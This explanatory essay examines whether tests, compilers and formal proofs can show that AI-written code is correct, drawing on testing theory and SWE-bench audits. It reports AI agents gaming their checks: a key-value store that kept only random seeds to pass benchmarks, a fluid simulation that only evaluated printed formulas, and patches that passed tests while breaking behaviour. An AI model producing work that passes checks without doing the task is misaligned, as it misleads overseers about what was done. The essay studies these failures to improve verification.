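# Can tests, compilers and formal specifications establish that AI-produced work is correct?

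## What do tests, compilers and specifications check, and what does "ground truth" mean here?

Software developers have long used automatic checks to decide whether a program is acceptable. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its programming language, and a proof checker verifies each step of a mathematical argument that the program meets a stated requirement. AI systems now produce code faster than people can review it, as the Microsoft researcher Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization*, so developers often run these checks on code that nobody has read. The value of passing a check depends on what the check compares the program with.

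### A sorting function and its specification

A program turns an input into an output. A function that sorts numbers, for example, should turn the list [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. To define sorting in general, someone has to state which outputs are acceptable for every possible list, and that statement is a specification. Mathematically, it is a relation R, the set of all input-output pairs in which the output is acceptable for the input. *Programming Without Refining* (2018) defines a program as correct with respect to R if and only if the function it computes "refines" R. Roughly, this means that for each input R covers, the program finishes and returns an output R allows. So a program is correct or incorrect only relative to some specification.

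R is a relation because one input may have several acceptable outputs. If two people on a list are both forty, a sort by age may put either of them first, unless somebody adds a rule about ties.

Two conditions are enough to specify correct sorting of numbers. *Loop invariants* (2012) writes them as sorted(a), meaning that each element is no greater than the next, and perm(a, old a), meaning that the output contains exactly the input's elements, each the same number of times. *Modular Verification of Recursive Programs* (2009) uses the same pair for Quicksort. Both are needed, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second. Without the requirement that each element appear the same number of times, a function that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] would satisfy both conditions.

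A specification can differ from what the people who want the program intend. Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this might mean [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. Either reading gives a valid R, and only the person who made the request can choose between them. The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, holds that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the program, so the program has to change where the two disagree. Turner admits that this is an idealisation. People also revise specifications, for instance when they find that one does not express what the client wanted.

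### What each check looks at

A test needs an input and an oracle, which is some means of judging the output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true or false. The function is partial, so it may give no verdict on some records. The simplest oracle for sorting is a stored answer. The tester runs the function on [3, 1, 2] and compares the result with [1, 2, 3]. Another oracle checks the output against the two conditions, which lets the tester try thousands of random lists without storing any answers. Oracles can also be wrong. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls them heuristic devices and names their two errors the "miss", a false acceptance of wrong work, and the "false alarm", a false rejection of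 correct work.

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. It also checks that the code follows the language's grammar and, in many languages, that the types match. For example, a function declared to return a list of integers must not return a word. The function that returns its input unchanged passes these checks. An ordinary compiler is never given the two sorting conditions, so it cannot enforce them.

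A proof checker does receive them, as a formal specification, together with a proof that they hold for every list. It checks that each step follows from earlier steps by the rules of logic. According to Lahiri, tests compare a program with its specification on finitely many inputs, while a proof covers all of them. The user has to trust the checker, but not whoever found the proof, human or AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that a checker is usually easier to verify than the tools that search for proofs, because it is a relatively small program.

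### Two senses of "ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the reference answer that the organisers of a benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems) treat as final when they score a submission. This reference answer is a stored output or a hidden test suite. The phrase can also mean whether the work really does what it should. Barr and colleagues use it in this second sense. Their ground truth is an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right answer, and they say nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. They use G to define how good a real oracle D is. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that it accepts nothing wrong, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it rejects nothing right.

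Engineers who build AI agents use the phrase "ground truth" a little more broadly. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises that an agent should gain "ground truth" from its environment at each step, for example from the results of running code. Running a program establishes what it printed for a given input, but not whether that output was correct. The guide still calls for human review to check whether a solution fits the wider system's requirements.

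Reference answers can be a poor guide to what is correct. SciCode is a benchmark of research-level scientific programming on which the strongest models of 2026 had all scored around 60% of subproblems. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of all 65 test problems by domain experts, who found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the benchmark to reject correct solutions. Thirty-three defects were wrong reference answers. Another 77 arose because the reference answer relied on a convention that the problem didn't specify, such as a choice of sign in a matrix factorisation where both choices are valid. On the corrected problems, the scores of twelve models rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Some of that rise must come from clearer instructions rather than fairer grading, since the new problem texts spell out the conventions. Even so, the old scores measured agreement with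 the reference at least as much as scientific skill.

Some benchmarks have smaller errors in their reference answers. One tax benchmark's rules set a floor of zero, but the program that computed its reference answers left it out. When *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) restored the floor, 27 of 300 answers changed. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) dropped two of 542 programming problems because their reference solutions failed the problems' hidden tests.

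Rerunning the reference program does not expose such errors, because its output will always match the answers it generated. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that three AI models separately produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference. The disagreement exposed a scale factor in the reference that the specification had never defined. Agreement among models is only a reason to investigate, since models can share a mistake. The paper also reports the opposite error, in which a test passes work that it should fail. In a fluid-simulation task, a 134-line program received full marks even though it simulated nothing and only evaluated formulas printed in the task's specification.

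### Revising until the check accepts

An AI coding agent usually writes a program, runs a check, reads the error messages and failing cases, then edits the program and runs the check again. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, Berkeley, September 2026) calls this the implementation–verification loop. Suppose the agent's first sorting function collects the numbers in a set, which discards repeats. A test on [2, 1, 2] fails, the error message shows that the function returned [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2], and the agent's next version keeps the repeats. If the tests had included only lists without repeats, the faulty first version would have passed and the loop would have ended there.

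The same verdicts can also train the AI model, which affects every program it writes later, not just the one in the loop. The model attempts many problems, each attempt that passes its check earns a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. Krentsel and colleagues credit this method, called reinforcement learning against verifiable rewards, with much of the recent progress in mathematics.

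### Three gaps

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish six things that people conflate when they talk about "passing the tests." The table applies their notation to a function that sorts a company's customer names.

| Symbol | Meaning | Sorting customer names |
|---|---|---|
| I | Intent: what the responsible people want from the program in use | Staff find each name where they would look for it |
| R | Requirements: the recorded constraints on behaviour | Names ascend by character code; the output has exactly the input's names |
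| M | Environment model: the conditions that the check assumes | Up to 100,000 names; nothing else edits the list during the sort |
| W | The real world in which the program runs | The company's actual lists, machines and users |
| P | The program and its configuration | The sorting code |
| E | The evaluator: the procedure that accepts or rejects P | A test suite |

(The "model" M is not a language model.) The loop runs until E(P, R, M) = pass. People want to know whether P satisfies I in W, and three gaps separate a pass from that conclusion.

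The *evaluation gap* occurs when E accepts a program that violates R under conditions that M allows. For example, if P drops repeated names and no test list contains a repeat, E accepts P even though it breaks the written requirements. The *requirement gap* lies between R and I. Character codes place É after Z, so a program that sorts by them can meet R and still file Émile below Zoe, where no one will look. The *model gap* lies between M and W. If M rules out changes to the list during the sort, but a second program adds a customer then, the new name disappears.

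A valid proof closes the evaluation gap as long as R and M stay fixed and the proof system is sound. It does not affect the other two gaps, and Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can in general certify that those gaps are closed.

### The store that did not store

Their main example comes from an experiment that several of them had reported in May. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system in which AI agents write key-value stores from scratch for a particular machine and workload. A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and later uses the key to read it back. One agent plans the design and another writes the code. Tests then check that each read returns the bytes last written under that key, a benchmark measures speed, and a further agent turns the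 results into advice for the next round. The team chose key-value stores partly because correctness seemed easy to check.

In one early run, about twelve rounds brought no progress, and then throughput jumped roughly sixfold. The new program passed the correctness checks, but a human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark computes each value by a fixed formula from the key and a small seed. The program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read. In the paper's example workload, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 GB, which exceeds the memory budget of 8 GB, while the seeds would need only 4 GB.

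Such a store is worthless to real clients, because data such as postal addresses can't be computed from a formula. Sixteen bytes have 2^128 possible states and 100 bytes have 2^800, so no program that keeps only 16 bytes per key can return arbitrary 100-byte values.

Krentsel and colleagues find both outer gaps here. R did not require the store to keep whatever values its clients supply, and M contained predictable values where W contains arbitrary ones. They classify the case as reward hacking because the optimisation selected a program whose score came from those gaps. They stress that reward hacking does not require an intent to deceive.

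The first half of the diagnosis is open to doubt. The example requirements that Liu and colleagues print already state that a read returns the "last Upsert" (an upsert is a write that inserts or overwrites). A store that returns anything else breaks that rule as soon as an unpredictable value arrives. If those requirements governed the run, R was adequate on this point and the model gap alone explains the failure. If M is read as allowing any 100-byte value, the failure could even be called an evaluation gap, because the tests tried only predictable values. Which label fits depends on where, if anywhere, the developers wrote the assumption down.

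The same project had a clearer example of a missing requirement. A specification set a memory budget of 8 GB, and the agent's first workable store used all 8 GB while idle, then ran out of memory within the first thirty seconds of the evaluation. The human author had assumed that any reasonable design would leave headroom. Adding an explicit headroom field to the specification fixed the problem.

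As for the seed trick, the possible repairs act on different gaps:

- A new line in R, requiring the store to preserve arbitrary client values, narrows the requirement gap. With the old benchmark the trick would still pass, because no test input would expose it.
- Benchmark values with fresh hidden randomness in every run narrow the model gap. The existing byte comparison would then catch the trick, although R would read as before.
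- Tests that restart the store or squeeze its memory, which Liu and colleagues also recommend, narrow the model gap if M had left those conditions out, and the evaluation gap if M already included them.
- A machine-checked proof addresses only the evaluation gap. With M confined to the benchmark's values, the seed-keeping program satisfies "return the last upsert", and a proof could certify it. With M widened to all 100-byte values, the counting argument rules any such proof out.
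- A monitor in live use, comparing returned values with those originally written, closes nothing in advance. It can reveal a mismatch between M and W early, and a release to a few users first limits the damage.

Whether a second shortcut from the project is acceptable depends entirely on M. In a recorded trace of requests to Meta's caching system, the keys happened to be densely packed integers, and the program used each key directly as a position in its table, without a hash function (which normally scrambles arbitrary keys to spread them evenly). The program was fast and correct on that trace, but it would silently return wrong results with most other keys. Liu and colleagues' fix is to shuffle the keys differently in every run. If the deployment really will have dense integer keys, they would instead have the developers state that in the workload description, and the same code would then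 count as legitimate specialisation.

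## What follows when a program passes a finite set of tests?

Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can test. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 pairs of factors, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so users need all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", and that a convincing case for correctness has to use the program's internal structure.

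Testing does show the absence of bugs if it covers every possible input, the oracle is right and the program behaves the same way on every run. This is practical for a function that takes a single byte, which has only 256 possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, testing every input to Dijkstra's multiplier would take about seven months. With two 64-bit factors, a common size today, it would take about 10^22 years. A sorting function accepts lists of any length, so no finite set of tests covers all its inputs. When testing every input is impractical or impossible, a tester needs to know something besides the test results to conclude that the program is correct.

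### Reliable and valid criteria

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart made an early attempt to say what that something is, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They studied rules for choosing tests. Let D be the set of inputs, and let OK(d) mean that the program's output on input d is acceptable. A test set T is a subset of D, and it succeeds if OK(t) holds for every t in T. A criterion C is a rule that decides which test sets are thorough enough. Goodenough and Gerhart defined two properties of a criterion, which Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates in logical notation:

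- C is *reliable* if, for any two test sets T1 and T2 that satisfy C, T1 succeeds if and only if T2 succeeds.
- C is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that satisfies C fails.

They prove that if C is reliable and valid, and one test set that satisfies C succeeds, then the program is correct on all of D. Suppose that T satisfies C and succeeds, but the program is wrong on some input. Because C is valid, some test set T′ satisfies C and fails. Because C is reliable, T must fail as well, which contradicts the assumption that T succeeds.

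The faulty sorting function from the previous section, which collects the numbers in a set and so loses repeats, shows that one of the two properties can hold without the other. Suppose a criterion requires one test list of a certain kind.

| Kind of list | Reliable for this program? | Valid for this program? |
|---|---|---|
| Three different numbers | Yes: every such list passes | No: no such list fails |
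| Any three numbers | No: [3, 1, 2] passes and [2, 1, 2] fails | Yes: [2, 1, 2] is allowed |
| Three numbers with a repeat | Yes: every such list fails | Yes |

Only the last criterion is certain to expose the bug, and a tester would already have to suspect the bug to choose it.

No row of the table has "no" for both properties. According to *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand observed in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If a criterion is not valid, the program contains an error but every test set that satisfies the criterion succeeds. Because the test sets all give the same result, the criterion is reliable. Every criterion has both properties when the program is correct, but when the program is wrong, a criterion has both only if every test set that satisfies it fails. To establish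 both properties, the tester therefore has to know which errors the program contains, and a tester who knew that would not need the tests. Staats (2011) lists this among Weyuker and Ostrand's objections in *The Influence of Multiple Artifacts on the Effectiveness of Software Testing*. A criterion can also lose these properties when a programmer fixes one bug and leaves another.

William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements in general. A standard argument from computability theory makes the result plausible. Suppose an algorithm could read any program and its specification and produce a finite set of tests that the program passes only if it is correct. Take any computation M, and write a program Q that, given a number n, runs M for n steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Q correctly implements the specification "always return 0"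 exactly when M never stops. Running the algorithm's tests on Q would therefore settle whether M ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle this for every M. A suitable finite test set always exists, but no algorithm can find it in every case. For a wrong program, any single input on which it fails is enough, and for a correct program, the empty set is.

In practice, testers use weaker criteria. Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement, and branch coverage requires them to take every branch. If the faulty sorting function consists of two library calls, one to build the set and one to sort it, a single test on [3, 1, 2] covers every statement, branch and path but misses the bug. Zhu and colleagues surveyed two decades of research on criteria like these and wrote that the exact relationship between the criteria and correctness remained unclear.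 Weyuker (1986) proposed axioms for such criteria in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* and found that only two of five existing criteria satisfied them all. In experiments on safety-critical avionics software, Staats found that the effectiveness of a coverage criterion depends strongly on how the code is structured.

### Hypotheses about the program

A few tests can be enough to prove a program correct if the tester already knows what kind of program it is. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) gives an extreme case, using simple LISP programs that only take a nested list apart and put the pieces together again, with no loops or decisions. If two well-formed programs of this kind agree on one input whose elements all differ, they agree on every input for which both are defined. Passing one such test therefore proves a program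 correct, as long as some program of the same kind computes the intended function.

Other results also restrict the programs they cover. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many tests suffice to show two programs equivalent if both belong to an identified finite set of programs, and that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the set's size. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* considers only control structures that a finite-state machine can represent, because the general problem has no solution.

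Marie-Claude Gaudel, Gilles Bernot and colleagues in France built a general theory of testing around such background knowledge. Bernot, in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, defines a testing context with three parts: a set of hypotheses H about the program, a test set T and an oracle O. The aim is to choose them so that

H + success of T via O ⇔ correctness.

A tester who takes "the program is correct" as a hypothesis needs no tests. With almost no hypotheses, the tester has to try every instance of the specification. Practical testing lies between these extremes, and stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests. The equivalence means that if a program passes T and later turns out to be wrong, at least one hypothesis in H was false. Gaudel therefore holds, in *Testing can be formal, too*, that nobody should present a test set without its hypotheses.

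Inferring that a program is correct from a finite set of passed tests mostly relies on two kinds of hypothesis. A *uniformity hypothesis* is the assumption that if the program is right on one member of a class of inputs, it is right on the whole class. A *regularity hypothesis* is the assumption that if the program is right on all inputs up to some size k, it is right on inputs of every size.

A finite set of tests can establish that a sorting function is correct if two assumptions hold. The first is that the function treats all lists with the same order pattern alike. For example, [3, 1, 2] and [30, 10, 20] have the same pattern, with the largest number first and the smallest second. Three numbers can form 13 patterns: six with no ties, six with one tie, and one in which all three are equal. Two numbers can form three patterns, and the one-element list and the empty list add one each, so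 18 tests, one per pattern, cover every list of up to three numbers. The second assumption is that a function that sorts all of these lists correctly also sorts longer ones. If both assumptions hold, a function that passes the 18 tests sorts every list correctly.

The first of these hypotheses is often easy to justify. A programmer who reads the code and sees that it only compares numbers and moves them around has in effect proved it, since such code handles [3, 1, 2] and [30, 10, 20] the same way. The second hypothesis is much riskier, because many library sorting routines use one algorithm for short lists and another for long ones. Tests on three-element lists would never run the algorithm for long lists.

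If the classes are too coarse, the tests can miss a bug. Bernot's example is a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. A regularity hypothesis limits the lists to a few elements, which leaves four numbers to choose, and Bernot divides the possibilities into 24 classes, one for each way of ordering four numbers. If a tester picks four different numbers from each class, no test includes equal numbers, so an insertion function that discards any number already on the list would pass all 24 tests. Giving ties their own classes raises the number of classes to 75.

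Bernot concedes that both kinds of hypothesis can look unreasonable, but argues that testers rely on them anyway and gain by writing them down, because a programmer can then try to prove them or refute them with further tests. Bougé therefore describes testing as a special case of proof, in which running the tests is the easy part. Theorists have disagreed about how much dividing inputs into classes helps. According to Staats, Richard Hamlet and Ross Taylor found that it may do little better than random testing unless the faults are concentrated in some class, though Walter Gutjahr later made a stronger case for it.

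### Mutation testing and the competent programmer

Mutation testing relies on a hypothesis about how programs go wrong. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as < in place of ≤. The tests "kill" a mutant if its output differs from the original's on at least one test. Zhu and colleagues define the mutation score as the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding mutants that compute the same function as the original. A surviving mutant often points to a missing test.

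One mutant of the faulty sorting function skips the step that builds a set. The test [3, 1, 2] does not kill it, because both versions return [1, 2, 3]. To kill it, the tester needs a list with a repeated value, such as [2, 1, 2]. The original fails on that list because it returns [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2], so the tester finds the bug while looking for a test that kills the mutant.

Budd and colleagues explain when surviving this process would show that a program is correct. Their *competent programmer hypothesis* is that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. Let P be the program and f the function it should compute. Suppose P agrees with f on every test, and the tests kill every program close to P that is not equivalent to it. By the hypothesis, either P is correct or some close program Q computes f. In the second case, P and Q agree on all the tests because both agree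 with f there. The tests therefore did not kill Q, so Q must be equivalent to P, which means P also computes f.

The number of "close" programs may be enormous, so mutation testing needs a second assumption, the *coupling effect*, which is that tests that kill the simplest mutants also kill the more complicated ones. Budd and colleagues prove it for decision tables, in which each rule lists a combination of yes/no conditions and the actions to take when it holds. Each table entry gives at most two mutants, so a table with 20 conditions and ten rules needs at most 400 tests to kill them, whereas the conditions have about a million combinations. The proof requires every rule to have a different set of actions. Without that requirement, they give two tables that agree on tests that kill all of one table's mutants, but differ on another input. For most full programming languages, no automatic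 method can always find tests that kill every non-equivalent program, because it would also decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do.

The hypothesis carries over only partly to code written by AI. Budd and colleagues justify it by the programmer's skill and "good understanding of the task". AI systems also make small slips, such as a wrong comparison or a loop that stops one step early, and mutation testing works for these as it does for human code. But the previous section described a key-value store that kept only seeds and a fluid simulation that only evaluated formulas. No small edit would have made either program correct, because the storage and the physics still had to be written. If the tests killed every small mutant of the fluid program, that would show that they detect small errors in its formulas, but would give no reason to think that it contained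 a simulation.

The hypothesis is therefore an empirical claim about the errors a particular AI system makes on a particular kind of task. A team could check it by collecting that system's wrong programs and measuring how much of each one had to change to make it correct. The hypothesis is least safe to rely on when the system has searched extensively for any program that passes the tests, because the search can find programs that no competent person would write by mistake.

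### From a pass to a probability

When the available hypotheses are too weak for a proof, a pass can still make correctness more probable. Suppose that a share p of candidate programs is correct, that every correct one passes the tests, and that a share f of the wrong ones passes too. Then Bayes' theorem gives

P(correct given pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, a thousand candidates include 500 correct programs, all of which pass, and 500 wrong ones, of which 50 pass. Of the 550 that pass, 500 are correct, or about 0.91. The result depends heavily on p:

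| Share correct before testing (p) | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The same test suite that gives good assurance on easy tasks gives little on tasks where the AI is usually wrong. The value of f depends on both the tests and the kinds of wrong programs the AI tends to write, so a suite that catches almost all human mistakes may catch few of the AI's. How often AI-written code passes its tests but is still wrong has to be measured, and the next section discusses this.

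A low p matters more when an AI can retry until a program passes. Suppose an AI faces 100 easy problems with p = 0.9 and 100 hard ones with p = 0.01, all with f = 0.1. If it makes one attempt at each, about 102 attempts pass, and 89% of those are correct. If it instead makes independent attempts at each problem until one passes, it ends with 200 passing programs, but only 54% of them are correct. The extra passes come mainly from the hard problems, where most passing programs are wrong.

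Larger programs are less likely to be correct. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability q, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly q^N. Ten components at 0.91 each give about 0.39. The earlier formula for the probability that a passing program is correct also assumes that the tests never reject a correct program, but the SciCode audit found that this benchmark's tests sometimes do. If a correct program passes with probability s, sp replaces p in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator.

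### The rule of three

Instead of asking whether a program is entirely correct, a tester can ask how often it will fail. A program that always gives the same output for the same input still has a failure rate in use, because the inputs arrive unpredictably, as Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain. Suppose that each input met in use has probability θ of making the program fail. If a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − θ)^n. The tester then looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

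(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, which gives θ ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can put the failure rate below about 0.001 with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that a program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests. To state the probability that this program's rate is below 0.001, the tester would also need a prior estimate, like p in Bayes' formula.

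The rule assumes that the oracle detects every failure. It also assumes that the program doesn't change during the tests or afterwards, so if a programmer fixes a bug, the count starts again from zero. The test inputs must be drawn independently and, most important, from the same distribution as the inputs in real use.

The sorting function that loses repeats can pass its tests and still fail in use when the last assumption is false. Suppose the tester generates 3,000 lists of ten whole numbers, each picked uniformly at random from one to a billion. The chance that any of these lists contains a repeat is about one in 7,400, so the function will almost certainly pass. If the company then uses it on customers' surnames, where repeats are common, it will fail often. Attackers also break the assumption, because they look for inputs that cause failures.

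### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a probability of failure of about 10^−7 to 10^−9 over a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to test for this. A system with a 10^−9 chance of failing in ten hours has a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would need 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is this low would take three times as many hours, all without a failure.

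Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to reach the life-critical target by fixing bugs as they appear. They extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the target corresponds to a failure probability of about 3 × 10^−15 per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

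They make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in every case.

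Fast computers can run enough random tests to bound very low failure rates for some programs. If a sorting function handles a million lists a second, and a program checks that each output is in order and contains the same items as the input, three billion tests take 50 minutes. If every test passes, the failure rate is bounded near one in a billion lists, provided that the randomly generated lists represent the ones the function will sort in use. If one real list in a million has some feature that the generator never produces, failures on such lists could make the real failure rate a thousand times higher than the bound, and running more tests from the same generator would not reveal them. A flight controller is harder to test this way because its inputs depend on the weather, the aircraft and the controller's own earlier commands, and a simulator has to reproduce all of these accurately,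 including the rare combinations.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini were similarly pessimistic in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They observed that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical targets, which often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini was still asking what regulators should do when expensive analyses that support very low accident probabilities so often prove wrong.

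### Tests as attempts at refutation

Dijkstra's remark closely parallels Karl Popper's argument in the philosophy of science that no number of observations can prove a universal theory, while a single contrary one can refute it. Popper also argued that a theory earns credit by surviving severe tests, which it would probably have failed if it were false. The claim that a program is correct is also universal, because it covers all the program's inputs. Bernot similarly describes the goal of testing as finding good potential counterexamples to correctness.

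The philosopher Nicola Angius develops the parallel in *The Problem of Justification of Empirical Hypotheses in Software Testing* (2014). On this account, a specification yields falsifiable hypotheses about how the program will behave, and a test is an experiment that tries to falsify one. Coverage criteria guide the choice of experiments, much as background theory does in a laboratory. Angius treats reliability estimates as Bayesian confirmation of these hypotheses, so tests can support a hypothesis as well as refute it. The quantity f connects support and refutation, since a severe suite is one that few wrong programs would pass.

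Refutation is less clear-cut in practice than in logic. A failed test shows only that something is wrong with the program, the oracle or the machine. A physicist whose prediction fails usually revises the theory, but a programmer whose test fails usually changes the program. This fits Turner's view that the specification has jurisdiction over the program.

In *Software Intensive Science* (2014), John Symons and Jack Horner doubt that the usual scientific methods for estimating error carry over to software at all, because ordinary programs contain so many conditional statements. A program with 100 independent yes/no branches has 2^100 possible paths, and a tester trying a billion paths per second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them all. Symons and Horner conclude that nobody can in general characterise how errors are distributed across such a program.

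Their argument counts heavily against extrapolating from tested inputs to different ones, though the rule of three still bounds the share of failures among randomly drawn inputs, however many paths the program has. An engineer who finds that a beam holds 100 kilograms and 120 kilograms can expect it to hold 110, because its behaviour changes gradually with the load. But a program may sort lists of 100 and 120 names correctly and fail on 110 if a branch depends on the length. Extrapolation then needs a uniformity or regularity hypothesis, which has to come from knowledge of the code.

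On the Popperian view, a suite that an AI agent has already used to revise its program is no longer a severe test of it, because the agent revised the program to pass those cases. Passing a test that the agent has never seen is better evidence that the program is correct.

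## How often is AI-written code wrong although it passed its tests?

Auditors measure how often wrong programs pass by collecting programs that have passed their tests and judging them again by a stricter standard, such as extra tests, a comparison with a trusted program or a review by experts. Most of the evidence on AI-written code comes from audits of one benchmark, SWE-bench, and benchmarks derived from it. No auditor has the perfect oracle G, so every result also reflects errors in the stricter standard.

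### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. These projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer responds to an issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that usually includes new or edited tests. Maintainers merge the change if they approve of it. Each SWE-bench task starts from the code as it was before one of these merges. The AI agent receives the issue and the old code, and has to produce a patch, or set of edits. It does not see the developer's own fix, called the reference patch, or the tests that came with it.

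The grader applies the agent's patch and runs two kinds of test:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. They check that the agent has fixed the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the reference patch. They check that the agent has not broken something that used to work.

The patch counts as correct only if all of these tests pass. The developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, whose code they could also read, so they had no reason to make the tests reject every incorrect alternative or accept every correct one.

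In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that has since become the usual version of SWE-bench. Ninety-three developers had reviewed 1,699 tasks to remove unfair ones. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), they flagged 61.1% for unfair tests, but checked only whether tests wrongly reject a valid patch. Tasks whose tests accept wrong patches could therefore remain in the selection.

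### Wrong patches that pass

EvalPlus was early to show, in 2023, that benchmark tests were too thin. Its added tests exposed failures that the original tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions, had missed, according to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reviewed 251 passing SWE-bench patches from one early agent and judged 32 of them incorrect.

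In a larger audit, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (March 2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu examined all 877 patches that three AI tools wrote and that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers also ran the projects' other tests, except those that check only coding conventions, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. These errors are the easiest to prevent because the tests that catch them already existed.

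Next they built PatchDiff, a tool that has a language model write tests to expose differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the reference patch. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Wu and colleagues calculate that 45 of the 260 were also among the 68 that failed the wider tests, and that 594 patches passed both checks.

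A patch that differs from the reference may still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the 22 patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy could not create the point (1, 2) and reported that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The developer's fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The AI's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 patches, including this one, fixed the issue but broke something else. Six fixed only part of the problem, three added harmful, unrelated changes, and two contained plain coding errors.

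If the share of incorrect patches in the sample holds for all 260, about 74 of them are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the wider tests although PatchDiff detected no difference. That makes about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or about 11%. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. Both estimates assume that the remaining 594 patches are correct, which nobody has checked.

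These numbers also give a rough value for f, the share of wrong programs that pass. The three tools each attempted 500 tasks, for a total of 1,500 attempts. If 97 of the 877 passing attempts were wrong, and every attempt that failed the tests was also wrong, then 780 attempts were right and 720 were wrong. That makes f 97/720, or about 0.13, and p, the share of correct attempts, 0.52. With the same f but only one attempt in ten correct, slightly more than half of the passing patches would be wrong.

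### More tests, different answers

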